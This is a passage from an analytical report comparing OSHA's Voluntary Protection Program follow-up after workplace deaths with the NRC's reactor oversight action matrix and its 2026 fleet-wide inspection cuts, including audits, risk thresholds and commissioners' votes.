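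OSHA adopted the idea in May 2013. Its seventh policy memo required a site's status to change to inactive within 10 days when a death or catastrophe led to an inspection. The regional office reviewed the inspection results and recommended keeping or expelling the site, and the head of OSHA made the final decision. The Center for Public Integrity's *Model Workplaces* described the policy as "automatic removal" after work-related deaths, but only the change to inactive status was automatic.

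### What the Inspector General found

The Labor Department's Inspector General audited the programme twice after that. The earlier audit, *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013), mostly covered the period before the new memo. It found 79 sites that OSHA had cited for serious violations between October 2008 and September 2012, after deaths, bad injuries, complaints or referrals. Of these, 55 stayed in the VPP with no change in status, 22 left or were about to leave, and 2 went on conditional status.

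So 70 per cent of the cited sites kept their standing. A similar share of sites with deaths and settled cases kept theirs in GAO's audit (17 of 27) and in the press investigation (65 per cent). The three groups aren't strictly comparable, since many of the Inspector General's 79 cases involved no death, but GAO's criticism had evidently not made OSHA much more willing to remove sites.

For 38 of the 79 sites, regional staff read the case file, made phone calls or talked to the local office, and 12 of those sites left the program. Follow-up at another 27 was more intensive and usually involved a visit, but only 3 left, perhaps because companies with the weakest cases withdrew before a visit was needed. OSHA could not say what follow-up it had done at the remaining 14.

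The Inspector General also criticised OSHA for not asking why its evaluations had missed the problems. When inspectors find serious violations at a site that a VPP team has approved, either conditions worsened after the team's visit or the team overlooked something. OSHA would need to know which happened before deciding whether to visit more often or train its teams better.

The auditors found that a site's injury rate could stay above its industry's average for up to six years, because OSHA used a three-year average, or four years for some small sites, to decide whether to require a two-year reduction plan. In fiscal 2012, 108 sites had three-year rates above their industry's average. OSHA had put 75 of them on reduction plans and 5 had withdrawn, but for the other 28 it had not imposed a plan or could not document one. For 22 of those 28, headquarters and the region disagreed about what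 the site's rates were.

OSHA kept its VPP records in at least 11 separate databases. Its public claim that participants' injury rates were 52 per cent below average relied on figures that often did not match its own evaluations. The figures and evaluations differed by half or more at 38 of 63 sampled sites. OSHA was also at least six months late in revisiting 127 sites, about 7 per cent of the total.

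OSHA accepted the recommendations but disputed the audit's main statistic, that 13 per cent of sites did not fully protect their workers. To get that figure, the Inspector General added the 79 cited sites to 157 sites with high injury rates over two or three years. OSHA replied that injury rates fluctuate, especially at small sites, and are only one sign of how well a safety system works. OSHA was right about that, and 13 per cent is better read as the share of sites that needed a closer look. But the reply does not account for the 28 sites that should have had a plan and apparently didn't.

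*OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information* (2017), a later audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, found that 23 of 1,410 federal participants had reported a death or catastrophe between mid-2013 and September 2016, and that OSHA had followed up properly on all 23. The auditors were investigating a hotline complaint that officials had ignored a contract worker's death, and found that the worker had not died at a VPP site. They did not publish how many of the 23 kept their status, but the failure GAO had described, in which OSHA recorded no decision after a death, seems to have stopped in the cases OSHA knew about.

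OSHA may not have known about all of the deaths at VPP sites. If a contractor's employee died at one, the contractor had to report the death but might not say the site was in the VPP, and OSHA's staff had no usable list of which contractors worked where. One site reported 1,478 contract workers but named none of their 97 employers. OSHA did not ask construction and mobile-workforce participants, about 12 per cent of the total, for their contractors' names. The agency agreed to improve its systems.

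### Whether OSHA did what GAO asked

GAO has closed all three of its 2009 recommendations as implemented. That seems fair for the one on documentation, because OSHA wrote the policy, began yearly audits of regional files, and passed the Inspector General's test in 2017.

OSHA's response to the recommendation on controlling the regions is more doubtful. GAO credited OSHA with better tracking of sites with high rates and new steps for correcting wrong figures. But Smith and colleagues found in 2011 that headquarters was not entering the corrected rates in its spreadsheet, and the Inspector General was still finding mismatched data in 2013.

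GAO's third recommendation was that OSHA set specific performance goals for the VPP. GAO closed it after OSHA produced the 2011 review, which made 34 recommendations, and a plan to carry them out. Nine of the 34 were complete by March 2013. The review had recommended only that OSHA form another team to choose performance measures. GAO did not name any goal that OSHA had adopted, and the current House bill would still require the agency to set performance goals.

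### The procedure today

The 2026 manual sets out what happens after a death:

1. The local office inspects the site. The region notifies the head of OSHA's office, even if the person who died worked for a contractor outside the VPP.
2. Within 30 days of the report, OSHA changes the site's status to "Inactive Pending Inspection". It asks the site not to display its VPP flag, and the site's Special Government Employees stop serving.
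3. If OSHA decides that the death was work-related and issues citations, the regional administrator is to send a notice of intent to terminate within 30 days of the citations.
4. Before sending the notice, regional officials review the site's safety system and meet its managers, nearly always in person. The managers can argue for staying in or choose to withdraw.
5. If the region decides against termination, the administrator emails the director of OSHA's cooperative programmes to confirm that no further action is required.
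6. If the region goes ahead, the site has 30 days to appeal to the head of OSHA, who makes the final decision.
7. A site that OSHA terminates goes back on the programmed inspection lists and can't reapply for three years.

These rules address much of what GAO found. Under them, each of the 30 sites would have changed status in a way headquarters could see. The Star site with seven serious violations would have faced termination unless the region decided otherwise, and it could not have stayed in the program just because its next review was years away.

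| What auditors found | What the manual now requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No VPP record of any follow-up after deaths | A change of status, then a notice or an email to headquarters | The email need not give reasons |
| Most sites stayed until their next routine review | A meeting and a decision soon after citations | There is no such step if OSHA issues no citations |
| OSHA might not hear of contractors' deaths | Regions must report them to headquarters | The 30-day rule on inactive status mentions only deaths of the site's own employees |

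The region still makes the most important decision, because it can end the case with an email. In 2017 the Inspector General described a stricter arrangement, in which the head of OSHA made the final decision, whether the region wanted to keep the site or expel it. Now the head of OSHA decides only if the site appeals. The deadline for inactive status is also longer than the 10 days OSHA set in 2013.

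Some discretion is right, because one death may be weak evidence about a site. But the officials who use it also run the programme in their region, and they don't have to explain a decision to keep a site in the programme. Giving a written reason for each of these decisions would take OSHA very little work, since they would involve perhaps half a dozen sites a year if deaths and catastrophes are as frequent as they were up to 2016.

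Regions have even more freedom when nobody dies. If an explosion injures one worker and inspectors find serious violations, the manual only encourages the region to meet the site's managers, and the regional administrator decides whether to take any action on the site's status. After a wilful violation, the region must hold the meeting, but the manual does not require any particular outcome.

OSHA automatically expels sites only for retaliating against whistleblowers, once there is a final finding against the employer or government lawyers have taken the case to court. Smith and colleagues had recommended such a rule. It makes sense for a programme that depends on workers to report hazards, but it means that OSHA has a firmer rule on retaliation than on violations that kill workers.

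A site on inactive status during an investigation of a death has to put away its flag, but it keeps its exemption from programmed inspections. This is because the manual provides for returning a site to the inspection lists only when the site withdraws or OSHA terminates its participation.

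## How the NRC sets inspection by each reactor's performance

The NRC places every reactor in one of five columns of its action matrix and inspects those in worse columns more. This gives it more choices than OSHA, which can only keep or remove a VPP site's exemption, whatever goes wrong there.

The NRC sets out the rules in *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual whose current version dates from May 2026. Resident inspectors follow a reactor's performance continuously, regional officials review it every quarter, and the agency publishes a letter on each plant every year.

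### Indicators and findings

The NRC judges performance in seven areas, which it calls cornerstones. The framework dates from 1999, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by the agency's top staff official.

| Cornerstone | Aim |
|---|---|
| Initiating events | Prevent events that would put safety systems to the test |
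| Mitigating systems | Make sure safety systems can cope with an accident |
| Barrier integrity | Keep the fuel cladding, cooling system and containment intact |
| Emergency preparedness | Respond well in an emergency |
| Occupational radiation safety | Protect workers from unnecessary exposure |
| Public radiation safety | Prevent releases that could harm the public |
| Physical protection | Keep out saboteurs and intruders |

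The operator supplies part of the evidence. About three weeks after each quarter ends, it sends the NRC its performance indicators, such as how often the reactor has shut down unexpectedly. Each indicator's colour depends on which thresholds it crosses. Like a VPP site's injury rates, these figures are only as accurate as the operator's records, but NRC inspectors are on site to check them. King reports that they have found few errors over the years, and very few that would have changed a reactor's column.

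The rest of the evidence comes from inspectors. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes how an observation becomes a finding:

1. An inspector notices something that could affect safety or security.
2. The inspector asks whether the operator failed to meet a requirement or standard, and whether it could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. If both are true, the problem is a "performance deficiency".
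3. NRC staff decide whether the deficiency is more than minor. The operator must correct a minor one if it breaks a rule, but it doesn't count as a finding.
4. Staff give each finding a colour.

A pump that breaks through no fault of the operator therefore produces no finding, even if the breakdown was dangerous.

### What the colours mean

The colour depends mainly on how much the operator's failure raised the yearly risk of core damage (severe damage to the reactor's fuel). The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) lists the thresholds.

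| Colour | Significance | Added risk of core damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in a million |
| White | Low | Above 1 in a million, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Moderate | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 |

For a large early release of radioactive material, the thresholds are ten times lower.

In simplified form, the calculation is

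added risk = (yearly risk with the fault − normal yearly risk) × fraction of a year the fault lasted

Suppose, using invented figures, that poor maintenance leaves a backup pump broken for 30 days. The reactor's risk of core damage is 20 in a million a year with the pump working and 57 in a million without it. The added risk is (57 − 20) × 30/365, or about 3 in a million, so the finding is white. If the fault had lasted only a week, the added risk would have been about 0.7 in a million and the finding green. The colour therefore depends partly on how soon somebody notices the fault.

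The method suits the first three cornerstones, which concern accidents in the reactor itself. No one can measure a badly run evacuation drill or a gap in a fence by its effect on the risk of core damage, so the NRC relies more on fixed criteria in the other areas.

A panel of officials reviews any finding that looks worse than green. The NRC aims to decide the colour within 255 days of identifying the problem, and then backdates the finding to the start of the quarter in which inspectors presented it to the operator. An operator can appeal, but the finding counts during the appeal. A reactor's published column can still be out of date for months while the panel deliberates.

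### The five columns

| Column | What puts a reactor there | Inspection | Who meets the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only green results, or white findings that the operator identified itself | Baseline | No special meeting |
| 2. Regulatory response | Any other white results | Baseline, plus a check of the operator's analysis of causes and its repairs | A branch chief or division director |
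| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow | Baseline, plus a deeper check that includes how far the problem extends | The head of the NRC region |
| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more yellows, or one red | Baseline, plus a broad review of the plant and its safety culture | The agency's top staff official, and the Commission |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | Special oversight while the reactor is shut down | The agency's top staff official, and the Commission |

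The "licensee" is the company that holds the reactor's licence. The Commission is the group of presidential appointees who head the NRC.

To leave Column 2, an operator must show inspectors that it understands the cause of the problem and has dealt with it. The reactor returns to Column 1 from the date of the inspectors' closing meeting, unless another issue is still open. Until 2023, a finding counted for at least four quarters, however quickly the operator fixed the problem. If a white indicator returns to green before the supplemental inspection, the NRC opens a substitute white finding so that the inspection still takes place.

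In Column 3, the NRC also looks at whether weaknesses in the plant's safety culture (its shared attitudes and habits about safety) contributed to the problem. The agency notifies Congress, the Department of Homeland Security and the state's governor, and its regional head normally holds a public meeting with the operator. If the reactor stays in Column 3 for three years, the Commission may ask the operator to explain its performance.

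Column 4 is much harder to leave. The operator is expected to meet the Commission within six months and to pay outsiders to assess its safety culture. The NRC records the operator's promised improvements in a confirmatory action letter and keeps the reactor in Column 4 until inspectors have checked them, even if all the original findings are closed. Real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters, according to the NRC's manual. For up to two years after the reactor leaves Column 4, the NRC's regional office can continue some of the extra oversight, including up to 200 hours of follow-up inspection.

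The NRC places a reactor in Column 5 by judgement, not after a set number of findings. The grounds include repeated serious violations, loss of confidence that the operator is keeping the plant within its design, and a pattern of failing to correct known problems. The NRC orders the reactor to shut down, and a special panel oversees it until the regional head authorises a restart, sometimes with the Commission's approval. A panel can also oversee a reactor that is already shut down with serious problems but whose performance the NRC has not judged unacceptable.

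If the response prescribed by the matrix seems wrong for a particular case, the regional office can ask to do more or less. The top staff official must approve any deviation and inform the Commission, and the NRC publishes the reasons. The reactor stays in the same column whether or not the deviation is approved.

### One reactor, several findings

The pump that added 3 in a million to the yearly risk puts its reactor in Column 2. Inspectors might then find more problems in the same cornerstone before the operator has closed any of the earlier ones.

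| New finding | Colour | Column now | Column before May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 in a million | White | 2 | 2 |
| Adds 5 in a million | White | 2 | 2 |
| Adds 9 in a million | White | 2 | 3 |
| Adds 2 in 100,000 | Yellow | 3 | 3 |
| Adds 4 in 100,000 | Yellow | 4 | 4 |

The third finding shows what the NRC changed in 2026. Three white findings in the same area used to move a reactor to Column 3, but now it stays in Column 2 however many white findings it has. If the faults occurred at different times, the first three findings together add 17 in a million, which would be yellow if it came from a single finding.

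Mirela Gavrilas, who then held King's job, made the staff's case for the change in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). She argued that each white finding should bring a response in proportion to its own risk, and that inspectors can already do more work in Column 2 when a reactor has several. No reactor had reached Column 3 by accumulating white findings since 2015. She also acknowledged that a reactor with persistent problems might now stay in Column 2 too long, and that inspectors would not independently examine its safety culture there.

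The historical record is weaker support than it looks, because an operator with two whites had a strong reason to avoid a third, so the old rule may have worked without anyone triggering it. The Commission approved the change in January 2026 (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). In comments published with the decision, one commissioner called it "premature to weigh in on certain elements" before the combined effect of the agency's changes was clear.

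Under another change the NRC made at the same time, the reactor would have stayed in Column 1 if the operator's own staff had found the pump fault, and inspectors would have checked the repair during a routine baseline inspection. The NRC also widened the definition of "licensee-identified" to cover problems found because plant staff asked good questions, though a fault revealed by the pump's failure doesn't qualify.

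Gavrilas estimated that operators had identified about a fifth of the white findings from 2015 to 2024. The argument for giving them credit is similar to OSHA's for not fining VPP sites over what an evaluation team finds, since people are more likely to look for problems if they won't lose their rating for finding one. But operators already have a duty to find and record such faults. Gavrilas also warned that the credit could hide a decline and lead to arguments over who found what. Even with the credit, the NRC still gives the finding its colour and inspects the repair.

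### No exemption at the top

Reactors in Column 1, the best performance category, get the full baseline inspection programme. Before the NRC's 2026 cut, that meant 2,012 hours of direct inspection a year at a typical site with two reactors, according to King. This is about 1,000 hours per reactor, less than the "thousands" in the agency's press releases. Even if OSHA reviewed a VPP site every three years and took 160 hours each time, the nuclear site would get nearly 40 times as many inspection hours a year on average.

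A top rating matters to an operator partly because the NRC bills each plant for the time inspectors spend there. Supplemental inspections raise that bill, and the operator also pays for its own investigation and repairs. OSHA does not charge for inspections, so a VPP site that is inspected less avoids only the disruption and the risk of a fine.

NRC officials also have less freedom than OSHA officials to overlook a bad result. An NRC regional administrator who wants to skip a supplemental inspection must justify the decision in a published memo, whereas at OSHA an unexplained email is enough to keep a site in the VPP after a death. The public can look up each reactor's column and read the inspection reports behind it, except for security details.

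The extra steps make it easier for officials to act on modest evidence. Moving a reactor from Column 1 to Column 2 costs its operator some money and causes some embarrassment, so an official doesn't need to be certain that the whole plant is badly run. Ending a site's participation in the VPP is a much bigger decision, which may be one reason OSHA so rarely made it.

### The system that did cut inspection

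The NRC used to reward its best operators with less inspection. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, it gave reactors letter grades. Three Mile Island had earned Bs, according to *Reactor Oversight Process*, a history by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the NRC.

After the accident, the NRC set up the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). One aim, according to the 1980 paper that proposed it, was to help managers decide where to use the agency's resources. Officials evaluated each plant every 12 to 18 months and gave it a category rating in each of several areas of its work.

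Like Star sites, reactor sites with high scores earned relief that other operators didn't get. The NRC issued 44 SALP reports in fiscal 1995, and seven sites with 11 reactors were in Category 1, the best, in all four areas (NRC, 1996). The agency extended the time between their evaluations to 24 months and planned to inspect them less.

SALP scores depended heavily on officials' opinions. Critics found SALP inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, King writes. Weaver, in *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, adds that it paid too little attention to the most important safety issues. When a score decides how much inspection a plant gets, two equally safe plants can get different amounts of inspection because different people judged them.

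The NRC replaced its Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP) with the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) at all operating plants on 2 April 2000. The ROP used published thresholds to assess much of what officials had previously assessed by judgement, and gave every plant the same baseline inspection programme.

Some judgement remained. NRC regions later recorded very different numbers of green findings, and the gap peaked in 2013. But a green finding doesn't change a reactor's column, so the differences affected plants less than they would have under SALP.

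Relief for good performers may return in some form. Gavrilas reported that other federal agencies consider an operator's past performance when deciding how much to inspect it, and that the NRC was taking steps to do the same. However, the NRC's 2026 inspection cut applied to all reactors.

### Ninety out of ninety-five

The five reactors in Column 2 for 2025 were Hope Creek in New Jersey, South Texas Project 2, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, and both reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee (NRC, 2026). The other 90 were in Column 1. Column 1 had 90 of 94 reactors for 2020 (NRC, 2021), 88 for 2023 (NRC, 2024) and 85 for 2024 (NRC, 2025).

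A government shutdown at the end of 2025 disrupted inspections, and the NRC missed its target for completing the baseline programme, according to *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026). Some reactors may have clean records for that year partly because inspections did not take place.

Ninety-five per cent of reactors get the top mark. This could mean that the industry is very good or that the scale no longer distinguishes good plants from mediocre ones, and there is evidence for both.

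King's figures show that reactors have become safer since 2000:

- "Precursors", events or faults that could have led towards core damage, fell by about 60 per cent.
- Sudden shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half their rate in the ROP's first five years, despite a slight recent rise.
- Findings worse than green averaged about 70 per cent fewer a year from 2015 than from 2000 to 2014.
- Indicators worse than green fell by 86 per cent over the same periods.

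The first two trends are the most persuasive, because they do not depend on the colours. The NRC has counted precursors in much the same way throughout, and a sudden shutdown is hard to dispute. The fall in findings is less clear, because the NRC changed some of its security thresholds and operators added equipment that makes any one failure less dangerous. The added equipment improves safety, but it also means that a maintenance lapse that would have been white 20 years ago may be green today, even if the staff were just as careless.

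So the average reactor has improved, but that doesn't show that the columns separate better reactors from worse ones. Gavrilas counted 84 findings worse than green in ten years, or about one per reactor every 11 years. If such findings occur at random, an average reactor has about a 92 per cent chance of a year without one, and a reactor twice as prone to them still has an 84 per cent chance. A single year in Column 1 is therefore almost no evidence that a reactor is better than average.

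Column 2 seems somewhat more informative. According to the NRC, six reactors were in Column 2 for 2022, including V.C. Summer and Waterford in Louisiana. V.C. Summer was there again for 2025, and Waterford had issues to resolve that year before returning to Column 1. If problems occurred at random among reactors, two groups of six would share two or more reactors less than 5 per cent of the time. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some plants have lasting weaknesses.

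Problems officially labeled as having low significance can also be serious. GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants* reports that another of the six, Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland, was in Column 2 because its staff had let foreign material get into an emergency diesel generator, which then failed. These generators power the safety systems when the plant loses its outside electricity supply.

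Plants in Column 1 also differ in ways the column does not show. The NRC notes whether a finding stems from human error, from poor handling of known problems, or from a workplace where people are afraid to raise concerns. When a plant collects many findings of the same kind, the agency records a "cross-cutting theme", which doesn't affect the plant's column. Gavrilas cites an NRC review which found that plants with such a theme were at least twice as likely to leave Column 1 within a year, and nearly twice as likely to have a precursor event.

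This warning may become rarer. A theme requires at least 20 findings about human performance in a year, or 12 about handling problems, and most findings are green. In 2026 the NRC tightened its criteria for recording green findings, which Weaver expects to reduce their number. The Commission has told staff to reconsider the thresholds for themes.

The columns are therefore better for identifying a few reactors with problems than for ranking the rest. The NRC uses them to decide where to add inspection, and they are adequate for that. They would be a poor basis for exempting the best performers, because 90 reactors would qualify. The share of reactors in Column 1 may also rise from 2026 without any change at the plants, because white findings that operators identify themselves no longer count.

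### The industry's own ratings

Nuclear operators also rate one another. After the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced people from across the industry to assess each plant. A description held by the NRC calls this "self-regulation through peer review" and says operators do it because one company's conduct affects all the others. INPO keeps its ratings confidential.

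The NRC does not use INPO's ratings to assign reactors to columns. NRC officials must consider INPO's conclusions at their annual review of each plant, but only as a check on the agency's own inspections. If INPO thinks poorly of a plant in Column 1, officials have reason to ask what their inspectors missed. The NRC added this check in 2004, after failing to notice severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The agency's letters to operators may not mention INPO's conclusions.

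GAO examined the NRC's relationship with INPO in 1991 because of concern in Congress that the NRC might be substituting INPO's work for its own. GAO found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations instead of conducting inspections, or routinely used them as a basis for regulatory action.

INPO's teams may well see differences between plants that the columns don't show, since they can judge both how well a plant is run and whether it has broken a rule. Outsiders have no way to check whether they do. When someone requested INPO reports under the freedom of information law, the NRC (2019) consulted INPO and withheld them as confidential commercial information.

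## When the whole industry is inspected less

On 25 March 2026 the NRC approved its fleet-wide cut in inspection, the largest since it introduced the ROP. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the changes "right-size our oversight program".

The cuts had begun the year before. Each inspection procedure sets a minimum and a maximum number of samples, such as pumps to examine or drills to watch. Inspectors used to aim for a number in between, but since July 2025 they have normally stopped at the minimum. The staff could make this change without a vote. The NRC's estimate of a 38 per cent reduction in baseline inspection hours includes this change, the March decision and a separate decision on security.

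### Where the hours come from

King set out the staff's proposal in February 2026. The figures are yearly hours of direct inspection at a typical site with two reactors.

| Area | Before | Proposed | Hours cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety, including engineering | 1,145 | 797 | 348 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 81 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 44 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 138 |
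| Problem resolution, event follow-up and checks of indicators | 327 | 165 | 162 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 773 |

The Commission then changed two items. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, engineering inspection falls by a further 117 hours a year, and the problem-resolution team gets back 35. If the other figures are unchanged, the new total is about 1,163 hours, a cut of 42 per cent, although the NRC's publicity still gives 38.

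Engineering inspection hours fall the most, by almost four-fifths. In these inspections, specialists from the regional offices look for hidden faults in a plant's design, testing and maintenance, such as a backup system that would fail in a real accident. They used to make one large inspection and three narrower ones every four years, which averaged 280 hours a year. King proposed replacing these with a single 175-hour inspection every year. The Commission made it every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year.

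Resident inspectors will no longer have separate procedures for flood protection, heat exchangers, maintenance, plant modifications and the accuracy of the operator's performance indicators. King moved the most important parts of these procedures elsewhere, arguing that they overlapped with other checks or rarely found anything. The residents will use some of the time saved to do engineering, emergency and security inspections that regional specialists used to do.

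Three emergency preparedness inspections move from every year to every two years. If a company runs some of its emergency work centrally for several plants, the NRC will inspect that work once. Radiation protection inspections go from seven procedures to four, and inspectors can complete one of the four remotely.

The staff also wanted to end the routine team inspection of how each plant finds and fixes its own problems. Every operator keeps a corrective action programme, a system for recording faults and tracking repairs, which a team of four used to examine every two years. The Commission kept the inspection but reduced it to two people every three years and limited it to the corrective action programme.

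### Which problems still count

The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a finding. Inspectors had used general questions and worked examples to decide whether an operator's failure was more than minor, and they often disagreed. Under the new test, a failure generally must have had some actual impact to count as more than minor.

For example, a maintenance error is more than minor if it causes an unplanned shutdown, but minor if it could have caused one but didn't. A problem with a safety pump is more than minor if the pump would not have worked when needed, but not if it lost some spare capacity and would still have worked. Public inspection reports normally don't describe minor violations.

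King expects the new test to be more consistent and to save time on trivial disputes. The test also removes from the record many faults that were caught before they did any harm. The official who signed for the NRC's Region III, in the Midwest, did not concur with the staff paper. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* describes a staff dissent, which warned that the new threshold and the loss of the problem-resolution team would together mean that fewer problems reached the public record and no outside team checked how the operator had dealt with the rest. The Commission answered part of that objection by keeping a smaller team.

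### Attack drills

Every three years, a mock adversary team attacks each nuclear plant in a form of laser tag, and the guards try to stop the team from disabling the equipment that cools the reactor core. The NRC has run these "force-on-force" exercises since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lyman (2026) reports that by 1998 the attackers had succeeded at 27 of 57 plants, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. He says performance has improved greatly since then, but 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year.

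Safford's memo of 2 April 2026 records the Commission's decision to hand the exercises over to operators. The NRC will run one at each plant during the current three-year cycle, and after that it will observe a single exercise run by the operator. It will also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", and a failed exercise will no longer be a finding in itself.

Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that operators know their own plants best, so their involvement will make the mock attacks more realistic. He said the NRC would still choose the target, and that both sides would learn more if nobody was trying to win. Guards and managers who worry about a bad mark may learn more that way. But an operator that helps plan an attack on its own guards has an incentive to plan one they can defeat. Without the labels, Congress and the public will also no longer get a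 yearly count of failures.

The NRC staff had instead recommended two NRC exercises in one visit, because a single exercise may end quickly or test only one route into the plant (King, 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*). Under the staff's proposal, operators could have written the scenarios, subject to NRC approval, and the NRC would have stopped observing the exercises that operators run themselves.

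Lyman calls the Commission's choice legally dubious. A 2005 law requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include these exercises and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could affect the results. The text King quotes does not explicitly state who must run the exercises, so the legal question is open, but the conflict of interest exists whatever the answer.

The rest of the security programme shrinks too. Two new procedures replace eight of the existing 11, and cybersecurity inspections move from every two years to every three. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says that inspectors should assess a plant's security as a whole instead of working through a list of requirements. Resident inspectors will carry out one of the new procedures after some training, though Lyman objects that they are already overstretched and not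 security specialists. Nieh defended the changes, telling reporters that nuclear plants are among the best-protected industrial sites in the country, according to E&E News' *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*.

### The grounds and the votes

King's main argument was that plants have improved far more since 2000 than inspection has fallen. Baseline inspection started at 2,165 hours a year and had dropped by only 7 per cent before the cuts began, while sudden shutdowns and accident precursors had fallen by roughly half or more.

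Crowell called this account of the hours somewhat misleading, because they had risen to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The new programme cuts inspection by about half from that peak. The years of heaviest inspection also came shortly before the fall in serious findings that King dates from 2015. Operators were adding safety equipment too, so the timing doesn't prove that inspection caused the improvement, but it fits that explanation at least as well as the idea that the extra hours were wasted.

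The NRC was also under instructions from Congress and the president. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the building of reactors, required the agency to report to Congress on how it could improve its inspections. In May 2025 the president ordered it, in Executive Order 14300, to revise the ROP "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". That order made it hard for the NRC to conclude that its existing inspection hours were about right.

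At first the staff planned to develop better performance indicators and then cut inspection in the areas the indicators covered well. They dropped the idea after industry representatives said the NRC already had access to enough plant data. Crowell called this a missed opportunity.

All five commissioners supported the package, but they disagreed about how often to inspect engineering.

| Commissioner | Engineering inspection | Main concern or argument |
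|---|---|---|
| Nieh | Every three years | Other inspections can sample engineering work when needed |
| Wright | Every three years | A visiting team gives a fresh view of how a plant resolves problems |
| Weaver | Every year for two years, then every three | The fleet's record justifies less oversight |
| Crowell | Every year | The NRC should measure the effect of this cut before making more |
| Marzano | Every year | Several changes at once could hide a decline in safety culture |

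Nieh's reasoning is described in Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Wright supported Nieh on engineering but joined Weaver, Crowell and Marzano in keeping the problem-resolution team. The final decision adopted the three-year interval for engineering without the two-year trial Weaver wanted.

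### What few findings can mean

According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, some areas took a lot of inspection and produced "very few findings or safety benefits". King's staff had measured the findings from each procedure and the findings per hour of inspection, and looked for savings where these numbers were low.

But the number of findings depends on several things:

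findings = faults present × share that inspectors notice × share that pass the screening

A low count of findings could mean that the plant has few faults, that inspectors are looking in the wrong places, or that the threshold for a finding is high. Inspections may also prevent faults even when they find none, because operators take more care over work they expect someone to check.

The number of findings can change substantially for reasons unrelated to safety, as it did during the pandemic. Findings reached a low in 2020, when Covid restricted inspections, and rose again afterwards. King attributes the fall to the disruption and the rise to the recovery from it. Both changes were much larger for faults that inspectors found than for "self-revealed" ones, which come to light when equipment fails or the plant's operation is affected. Self-revealed findings have fallen by 25 to 50 per cent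 over 20 years, which is better evidence that safety has improved because they depend less on how hard inspectors look.

The case against the problem-resolution team was weaker. Inspectors had recorded 972 findings under the whole problem-resolution procedure in ten years. Twelve were white, and the visiting teams had found none of them. But if the teams had made a tenth of all the findings, and theirs were as likely to be white as anyone else's, there would still be a 28 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 12) that they found none of the 12. Crowell also objected that white findings were the wrong measure, because the team's purpose was to judge whether the operator's own system for catching problems worked.

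*Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (Marzano, 2026) makes a similar point about engineering inspections. They look for equipment close to failing, so most findings have low significance. A backup system with a design fault can sit unused for years, and the fault matters only when the plant needs the system in an emergency.

The NRC could get better evidence by sending experienced teams to inspect a random sample of sites thoroughly, including areas that routine inspections rarely reach. If the teams found little, plants probably do have few faults. If they found serious faults in areas with clean reports, the routine inspectors were looking in the wrong places.

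Deterrence is harder to test, because any loss of it appears only after inspection is cut. If inspection deters faults, new ones should become more common where the NRC has cut its hours than where it hasn't. The agency could have cut inspection at half the sites first and compared the two groups, as researchers have done with workplace inspections, but it cut inspection everywhere at once, which left no comparison group.

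A regulator that inspects the whole industry less often can still look at when each fault began. Inspectors who come every three years will probably find more faults on each visit because they have had longer to build up. If operators are introducing new faults at the same yearly rate as before, the earlier, more frequent inspections were mainly catching faults sooner. If the rate has risen, those inspections were also preventing some faults.

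More frequent inspections catch faults sooner, which reduces risk even if operators are no more careful. As an invented example, suppose a hidden fault raises the risk of core damage by 6 in a million per year, and inspectors always find such faults on their next visit. With yearly visits, the fault lasts six months on average and adds 3 in a million to the risk. With visits every three years, it lasts 18 months on average and adds 9 in a million. The longer interval can therefore triple the risk from a fault, though the operator may find it before the inspectors do.

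King's inference is therefore most convincing for the overlapping checks by resident inspectors, who are at the plant every day and will see many failures soon after they happen. It is least convincing for engineering, where the Commission made its deepest cut. The Commission also suspended a planned review of the previous engineering programme and ordered a review 24 months after the new programme starts. If the NRC spreads the three-yearly inspections evenly, about a third of sites won't have had one by then.

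The new screening test makes the inference even less reliable. It will reduce the number of green findings even if nothing changes at the plants, so findings per hour may look low again at the next review. The NRC could then use the same argument to justify another cut.

### Relief that no plant has earned

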